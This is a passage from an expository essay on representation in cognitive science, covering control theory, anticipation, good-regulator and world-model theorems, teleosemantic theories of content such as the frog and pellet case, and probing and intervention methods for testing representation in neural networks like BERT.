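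Eliasmith thinks this discards the division into parts needed to explain a complex system. Control theory supplies such a division by distinguishing the plant, a physical system whose behaviour someone wants to influence, from the controller, which produces the inputs that influence it. The brain is the controller of the body, and the brain and body together are the controller of the environment. These divisions still hold when the parts are coupled, since engineers analyse a controller and a plant separately and then recombine them.

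He also points to a difference in speed. Bodies have mass, so they respond sluggishly to commands and smooth out rapid changes, which engineers call low-pass filtering. Signals between brain areas meet no such obstacle. Take an arm whose speed approaches a new commanded value with a time constant τ of 0.2 seconds, and a synapse with a time constant of 0.005 seconds. Each passes on a fraction

1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

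of a signal that oscillates f times a second. At ten cycles a second, that is about 95 per cent for the synapse and 8 per cent for the arm. Eliasmith finds it ironic that theorists who insist on the importance of dynamics should overlook this when they merge the brain with its surroundings.

The difference in speed is real, but it applies mainly to the outward half of the loop, since light reaches the eye almost instantly. Some processes inside the body are also slow, and a hormone may take minutes to act on the brain. When monkeys move a cursor with activity in motor cortex, no limb slows the signal down. If speed alone set the boundary, the cursor might fall inside it with the brain, and the hormone system outside. Eliasmith admits that there may be no general principle for finding boundaries, and he doesn't claim that they must lie at the skin.

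A difference in speed does let us analyse two parts one at a time. The head-turning model from the first section is dp/dt = −kx and dx/dt = (p − x)/τ, where p is the object's position and x the internal state. Let τ be 0.1 seconds. If k is 1 per second, x catches up with p within a few tenths of a second, before the head has turned far. After that, x stays about 13 per cent above p, because p is shrinking and x lags behind it. We can describe this fairly well as sensing followed by acting. If k is 5 per second, p and x change on the same timescale. Starting with p at 10 degrees and x at 0, the head swings about 0.4 degrees past the object and comes back, and no stage of the movement is just sensing or just acting.

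Van Gelder's description of the governor fits the second case much better than the first. But both cases have the same link from p to x and use x in the same way to turn the head. They differ only in how quickly the head responds. If x represents the object's position when k is 1, it is hard to see why a faster response should stop it from doing so.

A difference in speed also doesn't create a representation. The ripples on a pond change much faster than its water level, and neither represents the other. Conversely, a state that tracked the seasons would have to change as slowly as they do, but an animal could still use it to decide when to migrate. Eliasmith's argument supports dividing the system into parts, but whether a state of one part represents something in another must depend on how the first part uses that state.

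### Anticipation from coupling

Emulators explain how an animal can act on what is about to happen. Ecological psychologists answer that the animal may not need a prediction, because the light reaching its eyes sometimes already specifies the future, as tau specifies the time to contact. Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey went further in a 2010 paper on what the computer scientist Daniel Dubois had called strong anticipation. A system with weak anticipation uses a model to predict the future, while in strong anticipation the system's behaviour runs ahead of events because of how it is coupled to them.

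A simple follower shows how this is possible. Let x be the position of a target and y the position of the follower, which moves according to

dy/dt = k(x(t) − y(t − τ)).

The follower moves at k times the gap between the target's current position and the follower's position τ seconds ago. Suppose the target moves steadily at 10 degrees per second, k is 2.5 per second and τ is 0.5 seconds. To keep up, the follower needs a gap of 4 degrees, since 2.5 × 4 = 10. But that gap is measured from where the follower was half a second ago, and it has moved 5 degrees since then. So once it settles, it is 1 degree ahead of the target, although nothing in it estimates the target's speed or calculates where the target will be.

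The physicist Henning Voss had described a more striking case in 2000. If the target follows dx/dt = f(x), one can build a follower that obeys

dy/dt = f(y) + k(x(t) − y(t − τ)).

One solution is y(t) = x(t + τ), which makes the term in brackets zero. Under suitable conditions the follower settles into that solution and stays τ seconds ahead of the target, even when the target moves chaotically. Stepp reported in 2009 that people showed similar anticipation when they tracked a chaotically moving target by hand while seeing their own movements after a delay.

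Voss's follower is a less convincing example of doing without a model, because it contains f, the rule that governs the target. Stepp and Turvey can correctly reply that it never computes a prediction from f and then acts on it, but an emulator that runs alongside a limb doesn't have to predict and act in separate steps either.

Hiding the target would distinguish these systems. Without the correction term, the simple follower stops, Voss's follower keeps moving according to f, and a Kalman filter with the target's velocity among its state variables would continue at 10 degrees per second. In 1985 Wolfgang Becker and Albert Fuchs found that when a moving target briefly disappears, people's eyes keep following its path at a reduced speed. Anticipation alone is therefore weak evidence for an internal model. Behavior after the signal stops is better evidence, though the model may be very simple,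 such as a stored speed that gradually fades.

### What the theorems prove

Several mathematical results seem to show that successful control requires a model. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, published in 1970 by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Their paper's title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and people still cite the theorem as established. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, denies that the theorem bears on consciousness but accepts that regulation needs internal models, giving a thermostat as an example.

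The proof supports much less than its title claims. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. Even this is true of only some good regulators. In a cold room with two equally good heaters, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them does as well as one that always uses the left heater, but Conant and Ashby set the coin-tossing regulator aside as "unnecessarily complex". They counted the other regulator's rule as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the room, but a rule that assigned the same action to every state would count too. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also notes the criticism that the theorem's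 definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a result that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. An agent is a good regulator in their sense if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

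For instance, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, so the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. Each minute, after any switching, the room is at 19 or 20 if the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 if it is off. The observer can therefore say that a thermostat in the "on" state believes the room is at 19 or 20. That belief implies that the room will be at 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then registers 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. Otherwise, the room must be at 20, which fits the belief that goes with "on". The beliefs change as a reasonable person's would, except that the thermostat does not retain everything it could have worked out.

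These beliefs can be false. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees while the heater is off, the "off" belief is wrong. But the standard of correctness comes from the observer. Someone who found a wider range of temperatures acceptable could choose a larger set of joint states and attribute a vaguer belief that would still be true in the cold room. The observer also decides where the agent ends and which side to call the agent, so the theorem does not support the kind of natural boundary Eliasmith was looking for.

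Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop regulates a door's position, so the theorem applies to it, but it has only one state and its "belief" never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Many of the agents that interest cognitive scientists, such as those Beer studied, lie in between. The theorem therefore shows that one can always describe a good regulator as having a model, but it does not establish when that description is worth taking seriously.

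#### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham gave control theory a more exact result in 1976. Cruise control illustrates it. Suppose that holding a car's speed on a long hill takes 10 extra units of force, and that the controller adds 2 units for every km/h the car is below its target. The car will climb the hill 5 km/h too slowly, because only that error produces the 10 units. A different controller keeps increasing the force while the car is too slow. When the extra force reaches 10 units, the error disappears and the controller keeps 10 as a stored value, which matches the hill. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a wave, a controller would need an internal oscillation of the same frequency.

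In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. This version assumes that the environment runs independently of the controller, that the controller always brings the whole system to its target and keeps it there, and that once on target, the controller's changes no longer depend on the thing it controls. It follows that the controller models the whole system, in the sense that its states are a simplified version of the system's states and change in step with them. To conclude that the controller models the environment alone, one must also assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system on target, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice.

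They connect the assumption that the controller runs by itself while the system is on target with the idea of decouplability in cognitive science. But the principle takes decoupling as a premise and derives a model from it, so it doesn't show that good control requires decoupling. The premise also fails in common cases. If gusts of wind keep disturbing the car and the controller only has to keep the speed within a range, the controller must keep reacting to the speed. The Watt governor falls outside the principle for another reason. Like the first cruise control, it can hold the valve further open only if the engine runs slower, so it never fully compensates for a heavier load.

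#### General agents and world models

The phrase "world model" has many uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they include video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They proved that one can recover such estimates by observing how a sufficiently general agent chooses its actions. They assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent's goals may be sequences of many steps in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences.

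The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.8 each time a robot pushes it. The robot's first action commits it to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or it opens more than k times. When k is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of about 0.68, so a perfect agent chooses it. When k is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of about 0.62, so the agent switches. An outsider can infer from the switch between 7 and 8 that the door's probability of opening is close to 0.8.

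For an agent that can handle goals of up to n steps, and whose chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and n = 101, this is about 0.06. Reducing it to 0.006 requires an n of about 10,000. The result depends on the agent pursuing long goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only at bringing about the right *next* state, its choices put no useful limits on any of these probabilities. This is compatible with Brooks's view of simple reactive behaviour, though they present their main theorem as showing that an agent can't become general without learning a model.

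They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the guaranteed estimates are less accurate.

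Unlike Virgo's theorem, these results require the recovered probabilities to be approximately true of the environment, a test that a doorstop could not pass. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows its environment in any deeper sense.

An agent might look up its first move for every bet in an enormous table. An outsider could work out from its choices that the door opens 80 per cent of the time, though no entry in the table stands for that figure. If someone oiled the door and changed how often it opens, many entries would need separate corrections. Another agent might calculate all its moves from a single stored value of 0.8 and would need only one correction. Both agents make the same choices before the door is oiled, so the theorem applies equally to both.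 One would have to look inside them to tell which has an internal state that stands for the door's chance of opening.

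## Conditions proposed for counting a state as a representation, from 2007

An engineer who inspected the agent that calculates its bets on the sticky door would find a stored value of 0.8. She would probably say that this value represents the door's chance of opening, but it is unclear what calling it a representation adds to saying that the agent stores the number and calculates with it. Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard complained in 2003 that cognitive scientists used the word "representation" so loosely that they couldn't agree even on whether the Watt governor contains representations. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey proposed a stricter test in his book *Representation Reconsidered*.

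### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey asked what a state has to do to be a representation, whereas earlier philosophers had mostly asked how representations get their content. He called his question the job description challenge. To meet it, a theorist must show that what the state does in the system can be explained partly by the fact that it stands for something.

*Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011), a review of the book, repeats Ramsey's comparison with a pump. Suppose a biologist calls a structure in an organism a pump, then explains that all it does is absorb a chemical. She has described a sponge, because a pump has to move something from one place to another. Likewise, a scientist who calls a brain state a representation has to describe it doing something recognisably like what maps and signs do. Maps and signs represent things because people use them that way. Driftwood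 that happens to lie in the shape of a route to a nearby lake represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the lake.

Ramsey thought many of the states neuroscientists call representations are only receptors, which respond reliably to some condition and pass the effect on. A cell that fires for edges is a typical example. But the firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire, and nobody thinks it represents the pulling of the trigger. Fred Dretske had proposed that a state represents a condition only if its function is to respond to that condition. This requirement doesn't exclude the firing pin, because gunsmiths put it there to respond to the trigger. Ramsey also imagined planting a tree for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the sun's position, and he would plant the tree because of that dependence, but he would use the shadow to keep cool,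 not as a sign of where the sun is.

The hidden units of connectionist networks also fail this test. The unit in Hinton's network that tracks a person's generation passes its activity to the next layer much as the pin passes on a blow. Some connectionists said instead that a network's knowledge is held tacitly in its weights as a whole. Ramsey answered that this only restates how the network is disposed to respond. A vase is disposed to break when someone hits it, but it doesn't represent that fact. He suspected that psychologists who relied on such states were returning to behaviourism without noticing.

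Ramsey accepted states that work as parts of an inner model. When a driver plans a route by moving a finger along a map, the finger stands for the car because the map's layout matches the roads and she is using the map in their place. A rat could use an internal map of a maze in the same way, and an animal could use one of Grush's emulators to keep track of an object in the dark. Ramsey was less sure about the intermediate results of a calculation. Someone multiplying 23 by 57 might first get 1,150 and 161 and then add them. These partial results seem to stand for numbers, as the final 1,311 does, but he came to doubt that standing for numbers was part of their function.

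Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that receptors and inner models are less different than Ramsey thought. A thermostat's metal strip curls more as the room warms, so the order of its possible shapes matches the order of possible temperatures, and the heating system relies on that match. Paweł Gładziejewski, who defends inner models, proposed in 2015 that the state must also guide action, be able to work while decoupled from what it models, and let the system detect its own errors. An ordinary thermostat's strip guides the heating but meets neither of the other two conditions.

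Tonneau thinks that inner models fail Ramsey's test as well. A paper map represents roads because someone who can see it and knows about roads uses it as a map, and nobody inside the brain can do this. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers that a representation needs no reader. On his view, a state has content because of how the system produces it, processes it and acts on it. If he is right, a theory must still specify which of these facts determine what the state is about.

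### What a frog gets wrong when it snaps at a pellet

Frogs snap at passing flies, and in the laboratory they also snap at small dark pellets. Activity in the frog's tectum, here called T, triggers the snap. If T means "fly", the frog misrepresents the pellet, but if T means "fly or pellet" or "small dark moving thing", the frog represents the pellet correctly and just gets no food. This is the disjunction problem again, and the main theories of content handle it differently.

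In a hypothetical pond, a frog's internal state T occurs 1,000 times in a summer, 900 times for a fly, 80 times for another edible insect and 20 times for a drifting seed. When T occurs, the probability is 0.9 that a fly is there, 0.98 that food is there and 1 that a small dark moving thing is there. If content is simply information, and the most reliable connection determines it, then T means "small dark moving thing" and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error. In 1981 Dretske tried to allow for error by counting only the information that a state carries while the animal is learning to use it. Fodor objected that a pellet would have set off T during that period too, so the information was about flies or pellets all along.

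Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanisms that use a state, which philosophers call its consumers. As Shea summarises her theory, a state's content is the condition that explains why the behaviour it prompts led systematically to survival and reproduction. For example, when bees see a certain dance, they fly 400 metres from the hive. This helped earlier hives when there was nectar at that distance, so the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away. Snapping helped earlier frogs when the thing they caught was food, so T means roughly "food there" and misrepresents the pellet. T would mean this even in a pond where seeds caused 950 of the 1,000 occurrences, provided that the others fed the frogs.

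Fodor replied that if nearly every small dark moving thing in the frogs' history was a fly, selection for catching flies was equally selection for catching small dark moving things. Millikan's defenders can answer that the frogs survived because flies are nourishing, not because they are dark. Karen Neander also bases content on function, but she reached the opposite conclusion about the pellet. She considered what the visual system has the function of responding to, which can include size and motion but not nourishment. On her theory T means something like "small dark moving thing", which agrees with how vision scientists describe such cells. Natural selection therefore doesn't settle what T represents until one has decided which system's function determines its content.

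A theory based on a state's role in processing does little to settle what T represents in a frog, because T leads to a snap and a swallow whether the object is a fly or a pellet. A person's thought that something is a fly has a richer role, since she would give it up if she found that the thing was made of lead. But if every such connection matters, two people with different beliefs about flies can't share the thought, so defenders of the theory have to say which connections matter.

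Structural correspondence can explain how the frog aims. Neighbouring places in the tectum respond to neighbouring directions in the visual field, and the active place determines the direction of the strike. This correspondence could make T mean "20 degrees to the left", but it holds for pellets as well as flies, and for anything else with the same arrangement. Ramsey answered a similar objection about the rat by saying that its inner map represents the maze it is actually running through, even if other mazes have the same shape. Applied to the frog, this answer would make T an accurate guide to the pellet's position but leave open whether T represents the pellet as food.

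### Shea's task functions

On Shea's account, a system's history determines which outcomes count as successes, and he calls these outcomes task functions. The content of the system's internal states comes from the correlations and structural correspondences with the world that explain how it achieves those outcomes.

A task function must be robust, meaning that the system produces the outcome in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A ball that kept shaking doesn't qualify, even though it would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, because it shakes in the same way whatever happens. If a mechanism responds to 19.5, 20 and 20.5 degrees, these count as one type of input for it. An increase in light would count as a different input if the mechanism also responded to it. Shea allows that even an automatic behaviour such as the frog's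 snap can be robust.

The outcome's past effects must also help to explain why the system still produces it. Larry Wright defined functions this way in 1973, but his definition was too broad. It would count leaking as the function of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes close enough to mend it. Shea therefore names particular processes that stabilise an outcome. One is natural selection, which works across generations. Another is the outcome's contribution to an individual organism's survival, as when a bacterium detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, tumbles and swims off in a new direction.

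Learning from feedback is the other stabilising process. In an experiment by Wolpert and Landy, people had to touch a screen quickly. They gained 100 points for hitting one circle and lost 100 for hitting another that overlapped it, so the overlap was worth nothing. They came to touch mainly the part of the rewarded circle outside the overlap. The points they had won and lost explain why they now reach as they do, so for Shea touching this region is a task function, whether or not points ever helped anyone's ancestors to survive. Shea also allows a designer's intentions to take the place of a stabilising process.

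On Shea's account, an internal state gets its content from a relation that the system can exploit, either a correlation or a structural correspondence. That relation must directly explain how the system performs its task functions. Catching food is a plausible task function for the frog. T's correlation with food directly explains why snapping when T occurs catches food, whereas its correlation with small dark moving things explains this only because most of those things are food. On this account, T seems to mean something like "food there", and the frog misrepresents the pellet. Cells at an earlier stage could still represent size or motion, if the frog's brain combines these to find food.

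The rat's place cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the maze. On this account, that match gives the cells content only if the rat uses it, for example by choosing the route with the fewest steps from cell to cell. Even an exact match is not a representation if it makes no difference to what the rat does. This requirement excludes most of the countless other things that share the structure.

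Shea thinks that contents fixed in this way meet a demand like Ramsey's. One could label a rifle's firing pin "trigger pulled", but the label would add nothing to the mechanical explanation. However, a full account of the frog's neurons wouldn't explain why their activity leads to a meal in a pond but not in a laboratory full of pellets unless it also related that activity to food.

A well-known objection concerns a frog that lightning creates by chance, identical to a real one in every particle. It would snap at flies just as well, but it has no history, so T would mean nothing. Shea accepts this, arguing that the frog has no successes to explain yet. Once it has kept itself alive by catching flies, the catching has a function and T has content. Many people will still find it odd that two identical brains could differ in what they represent.

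Shea claims only that theories of this kind cover many of the explanations that rely on representations. He sets aside conscious states and beliefs in his book, so he does not account for a sailor's mistaken belief that the Pole Star is a firefly.

### Functions from training

Training a network looks much like learning from feedback. The network produces its current outputs partly because similar outputs reduced its error earlier. Since Shea assigns task functions to the whole system, nobody has to show that training favoured each hidden unit.

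His account may help decide what the network's states represent in Hinton's family trees, where the youngest people were also the only unmarried ones. If the states are about people at all, the account favours "youngest generation" over "unmarried". Generation directly explains why the network answers correctly, since a person's aunts belong to the generation above, while being unmarried explains it only because the unmarried people happen to be the youngest.

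The function a system acquires through training depends on what determined the feedback. If a robot frog learning by trial and error gets a point whenever something lands on its tongue, both flies and pellets earn points, so it acquires the function of catching small objects. If the engineer awards points only for flies, it acquires the function of catching flies, and a state that makes it snap at a pellet is a misrepresentation.

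The case is less clear for networks that learn from labelled examples. When a classifier labels a photograph "fly", its answer doesn't affect any fly, but a program compares the answer with a label in a file and adjusts the weights. If some of the labels are wrong, training pushes the network towards repeating those mistakes, which suggests that its function is to match the labels. The designer presumably wanted it to recognise flies, and on Shea's definition that intention can supply the function. But the content would then depend on the designer, much as the meaning of written words depends on the people who use them, and Shea set out to explain content that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter.

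Philosophers disagree about language models for similar reasons. These models first learn to predict the next word of existing text, which seems to give them functions that concern text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on people's ratings can give a model functions that concern the world, because people prefer true answers. A sceptic can reply that people prefer answers that *seem* true to them, so the training may only have stabilised the production of convincing answers.

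Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat it as an open question whether a vector's content depends on its inputs, its effects, the training examples or its relations to other vectors. They also point out that researchers describing trained networks use "feature" confusingly, sometimes for a direction in activation space, which is a vehicle, and sometimes for a property such as being a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a content. Finding out which properties a network represents is a different project from finding out whether single units or directions represent them.

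### Egan's explanatory gloss

Frances Egan doubts that a computational theory has to identify what fixes content in this sense. On her view, such a theory specifies a mathematical function, the steps and physical states that compute it, and the environment in which computing it is useful. David Marr, for example, proposed that an early stage of vision smooths the image and then finds where its brightness changes most sharply. The same circuit would compute the same function if someone connected it to the ears. When a scientist says that the circuit's output represents edges, she is adding a gloss that connects the mathematics to what she wanted to explain, the ability to see edges.

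The choice of gloss can therefore depend on the question being asked. "Food" suits an explanation of how frogs stay alive, and "small dark moving thing" suits an explanation of why they snap at pellets. Egan is a realist about the vehicles but not about a single correct content, so she needn't say which of these T really means.

This removes the disjunction problem, but it makes whether the frog has made an error about the pellet depend on what someone is trying to explain. That may be acceptable for a frog, but the person in prism glasses misses the object whatever anyone is trying to explain. Egan can agree that the reach fails and say that "the object is on the left" is a useful gloss for explaining why. Shea would add that missing the object counts as a failure because of the person's history of learning to reach. Egan's vehicles would also probably fail Ramsey's test, because their standing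 for something plays no part in the theory itself.

### How researchers use the word

Philosophers have mostly relied on cases like these, but Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test how researchers apply the term, in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. The analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who remained after exclusions.

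Participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which a neuron or brain area responded to pictures of faces. For each one, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity *represented* the stimulus, was *about* it, *identified* it, *carried information* about it, *responded* to it or *processed* it. The descriptions differed as follows:

| What the description varied or added | Effect on the answers of neuroscientists and psychologists |
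|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| A response to faces only, or to houses too | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" for faces only; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| The area alone, or as part of a larger network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
| One response to a house by an area that responds to faces | On average, they declined to say that it misrepresented the house |

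A very large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the activity in the experiments responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them, but on average they were neutral about whether it represented anything. Their answers to that question clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists should reform or eliminate it.

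Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the study, replied that concepts have uses besides sorting things into kinds. For example, engineers model traffic with the equations for fluids, but they would give odd answers to a survey that asked whether traffic is a fluid. Richmond suggested that a better experiment would examine what researchers can predict or explain once they describe brain activity as a representation. Richmond also wondered whether participants were being careful because philosophers were asking.

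The neutral answers may also have been sensible. A response to faces is only a correlation, and someone who thinks representation requires use should hesitate to call it more than that. Placing the area in a larger network suggests that something uses its activity but doesn't demonstrate it. A single response to a house could be noise. But if participants had thought representation strictly requires use, one might expect the larger network to have made at least some difference to their answers.

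In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker objected to Favela and Machery's label "mainstream representationalism" for the wide use of the concept of representation, because it is unclear what theoretical commitments come with that use. A neuroscientist who writes that a brain area represents faces may mean only that she can decode them from the area's activity.

In their 2026 comparison of philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, Baker and colleagues separate four properties that people have in mind when they call a state a representation. The state carries information, the information is useful for a task, it is in a format the system could use, and the system actually uses it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. A rat in a maze might have information about the texture of the walls in a convenient format, but no use for it unless it wants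 to climb out. A person who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it may find that the memory helps her learn the language later, though it hardly affects her behaviour now. Her memory would count as a representation if the definition required only potential usefulness, but not if it required present use.

They also show how choosing a task makes error possible. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose the fusiform face area responds identically to faces and sockets. If representing is just carrying information, its activity represents "face or socket" and is always right. If its task is to help identify other people, a response to a socket is a misrepresentation. Shea would look for the task in the brain's history. Baker and colleagues let it vary with the research question, and they accept that their framework cannot settle disagreements about which description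 of the task is right.

A representation's user can also vary. An injured-looking bird that leads a fox away from its nest exploits the fox's representation of it as easy prey. The representation is a mistake for the fox, but it serves the bird's purpose.

Because scientists use the term differently, two of them can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether a brain area represents faces. One may say it does because its activity carries information about faces, while the other says it doesn't because that activity doesn't guide recognition. Readers therefore have to check what counts as sufficient evidence in each paper. But loose usage doesn't show that brains lack representations. Favela and Machery themselves note that research on genes and viruses progressed without settled definitions.

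Baker and colleagues think that this variety weakens the question of whether brains really have representations, although one can still ask whether a brain really has the structure that a given account describes. But whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on what sets the standard for error. Millikan and Shea hold that the history of the frog's ancestors sets it, while for Egan the standard can change with the question being asked. Agreement among the neuroscientists in the survey would not have settled whether the frog is wrong.

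## Testing for representation in trained networks, from 2016

Researchers can read and change every activation in a trained network and choose the task on which they judge it, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of the frog's tectum. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) uses this access to turn philosophers' conditions for representation into experiments. She stipulates the task, so she doesn't have to settle whether a network's states would have meaning if nobody interpreted them.

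Harding gives the example of BERT, a language model, which might wrongly reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One might explain the error by saying that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation works only if some state of BERT represents parts of speech and did so incorrectly here. Harding proposes three criteria for claiming that a network represents a property. Its activations must carry *information* about the property, the network must *use* that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for an activation vector to *misrepresent* the property.

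### Probes and control tasks

In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks to see what could be read from each layer. To probe a language model for parts of speech, a researcher runs it on many sentences and records the activation vector for each word at one layer. She labels each vector "noun", "verb" and so on, then trains a probe on some of the labelled vectors and tests it on the rest, without changing the language model.

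The probe's score sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. Suppose every word is either a noun or a verb, and nouns and verbs are equally common, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about each word. If the probe always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer, its average loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The activations therefore carry at least about 0.85 bits of information about part of speech. A low score proves much less, because another kind of probe might succeed.

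A high score can also mislead, because a large probe can memorise which words are nouns as long as the activations identify the word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on arbitrary labels, the first score is little evidence that the network represents parts of speech. It would be much stronger evidence if the probe scored only 60 per cent on the arbitrary labels. Researchers also probe an untrained copy of the network to find out how much of the score depends on training.

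*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, points out that researchers have drawn several conclusions from good probing scores, and that probing supports some better than others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends stating whether a claim is about how a network forms a representation or how it uses one. Probing provides evidence only about how representations form.

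### Deleting what the probe found

A toy network shows the difference. It receives an image of an object x degrees to the right of the midline and y degrees above the horizon, and has to turn a camera to face the object horizontally. One hidden unit, h₁, has the activation x and another, h₂, has the activation y. The output is

turn = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂.

| Object (x, y) | Probe's estimate of y | Turn | Turn after setting h₂ to 0 |
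|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| (−5, 8) | 8 | −5 | −5 |
| (3, −6) | −6 | 3 | 3 |

A linear probe decodes y without error. It would also pass a control task, because it can't memorise arbitrary labels with two numbers. Deleting y changes nothing, but the camera never turns if h₁ is set to 0. Both units meet Harding's information criterion, but only h₁ meets the use criterion for this task.

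Trained networks seldom keep each quantity in its own unit. Suppose that the two hidden units instead have activations u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, and that the output is (u + v)/√2, which again equals x. For the object at (10, 4), u is about 9.9 and v about 4.2. Setting v to 0 gives a turn of 7, but this doesn't show that the network uses y, because the intervention also removes part of the code for x. Removing only y requires subtracting the activation vector's component along the direction (1, −1)/√2. That leaves both units at about 7.1, and the turn is still 10. Researchers who say that a direction represents something are usually referring to this kind of code.

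Nobody knows in advance how the later layers of a real network decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Her "ablate" intervention must make every successful and plausible probe less certain about the property while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. If the network then does worse at the task, it was using the information. Deciding which probes are plausible is partly a matter of judgement. She suggests preferring linear probes and excluding a probe if a smaller one of the same type does equally well.

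Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard. In "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT might choose "waves" over "wave" because it represents both which nouns are singular and which noun goes with the verb. An intervention meant to remove only the first kind of information could easily damage the second.

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way that an intervention with a clear effect can mislead. Suppose unit c carries y but no later unit responds to it, while unit d is normally always 0 but would turn the camera if active. A researcher replaces the part of the state along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with its value from another run. If c is −10 in the first run and 10 in the second, this adds 10 to both units. Since d is now 10, the camera turns. The diagonal direction carries information about y and affects the output, so it seems to pass both tests,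 even though the network never uses y. Comparing this result with separate interventions on c and d would reveal the mistake.

### Wrong states and wrong uses

In the first version of the toy network, if the object is at (10, 4) and something sets h₁ to −10, the camera turns 10 degrees left, away from the object. This looks like misrepresentation, because the turn would have been correct for an object at −10 and a probe trained on normal cases reads −10 from the state. Restoring h₁ to 10 corrects the turn.

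A different fault produces the same wrong turn. If h₁ is 10 but its output weight has changed from 1 to −1, the camera turns 10 degrees left. The probe reads 10, and the hidden state needs no correction. In the earlier prism case, one could blame either the wearer's representation or the later stages that used it, but in a network an experimenter can check which stage departed from its normal operation.

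Harding tests for misrepresentation with interventions she calls "modify" and "correct". In the "waltzes" example, the natural prediction is that probes will decode "verb" from BERT's activations for the word, and that changing the activations so that the probes decode "noun" will make BERT accept the sentence. If BERT still rejects it, the error probably has another source.

These tests leave some questions about content open. The unit h₁ could mean "the object is 10 degrees to the right" or "turn 10 degrees to the right", and on the second reading, corrupting the unit produces a bad command but not a false representation. Finding a second use for h₁ would help. If another part of the network used it to compute whether two objects were in line, the first reading would explain both uses.

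Some philosophers doubt that misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The paper also objects that tying the criteria to a task makes the resulting claims less general. This objection has some merit, since a network may use y in one task and ignore it in another. But a theory that doesn't allow for error can't distinguish the corrupted unit from the changed weight.

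Whether activations carry information also depends on the measure used. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, for Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Harding's measure is statistical and tolerates exceptions, so activations can carry information about parts of speech even if one of them misclassifies "waltzes".

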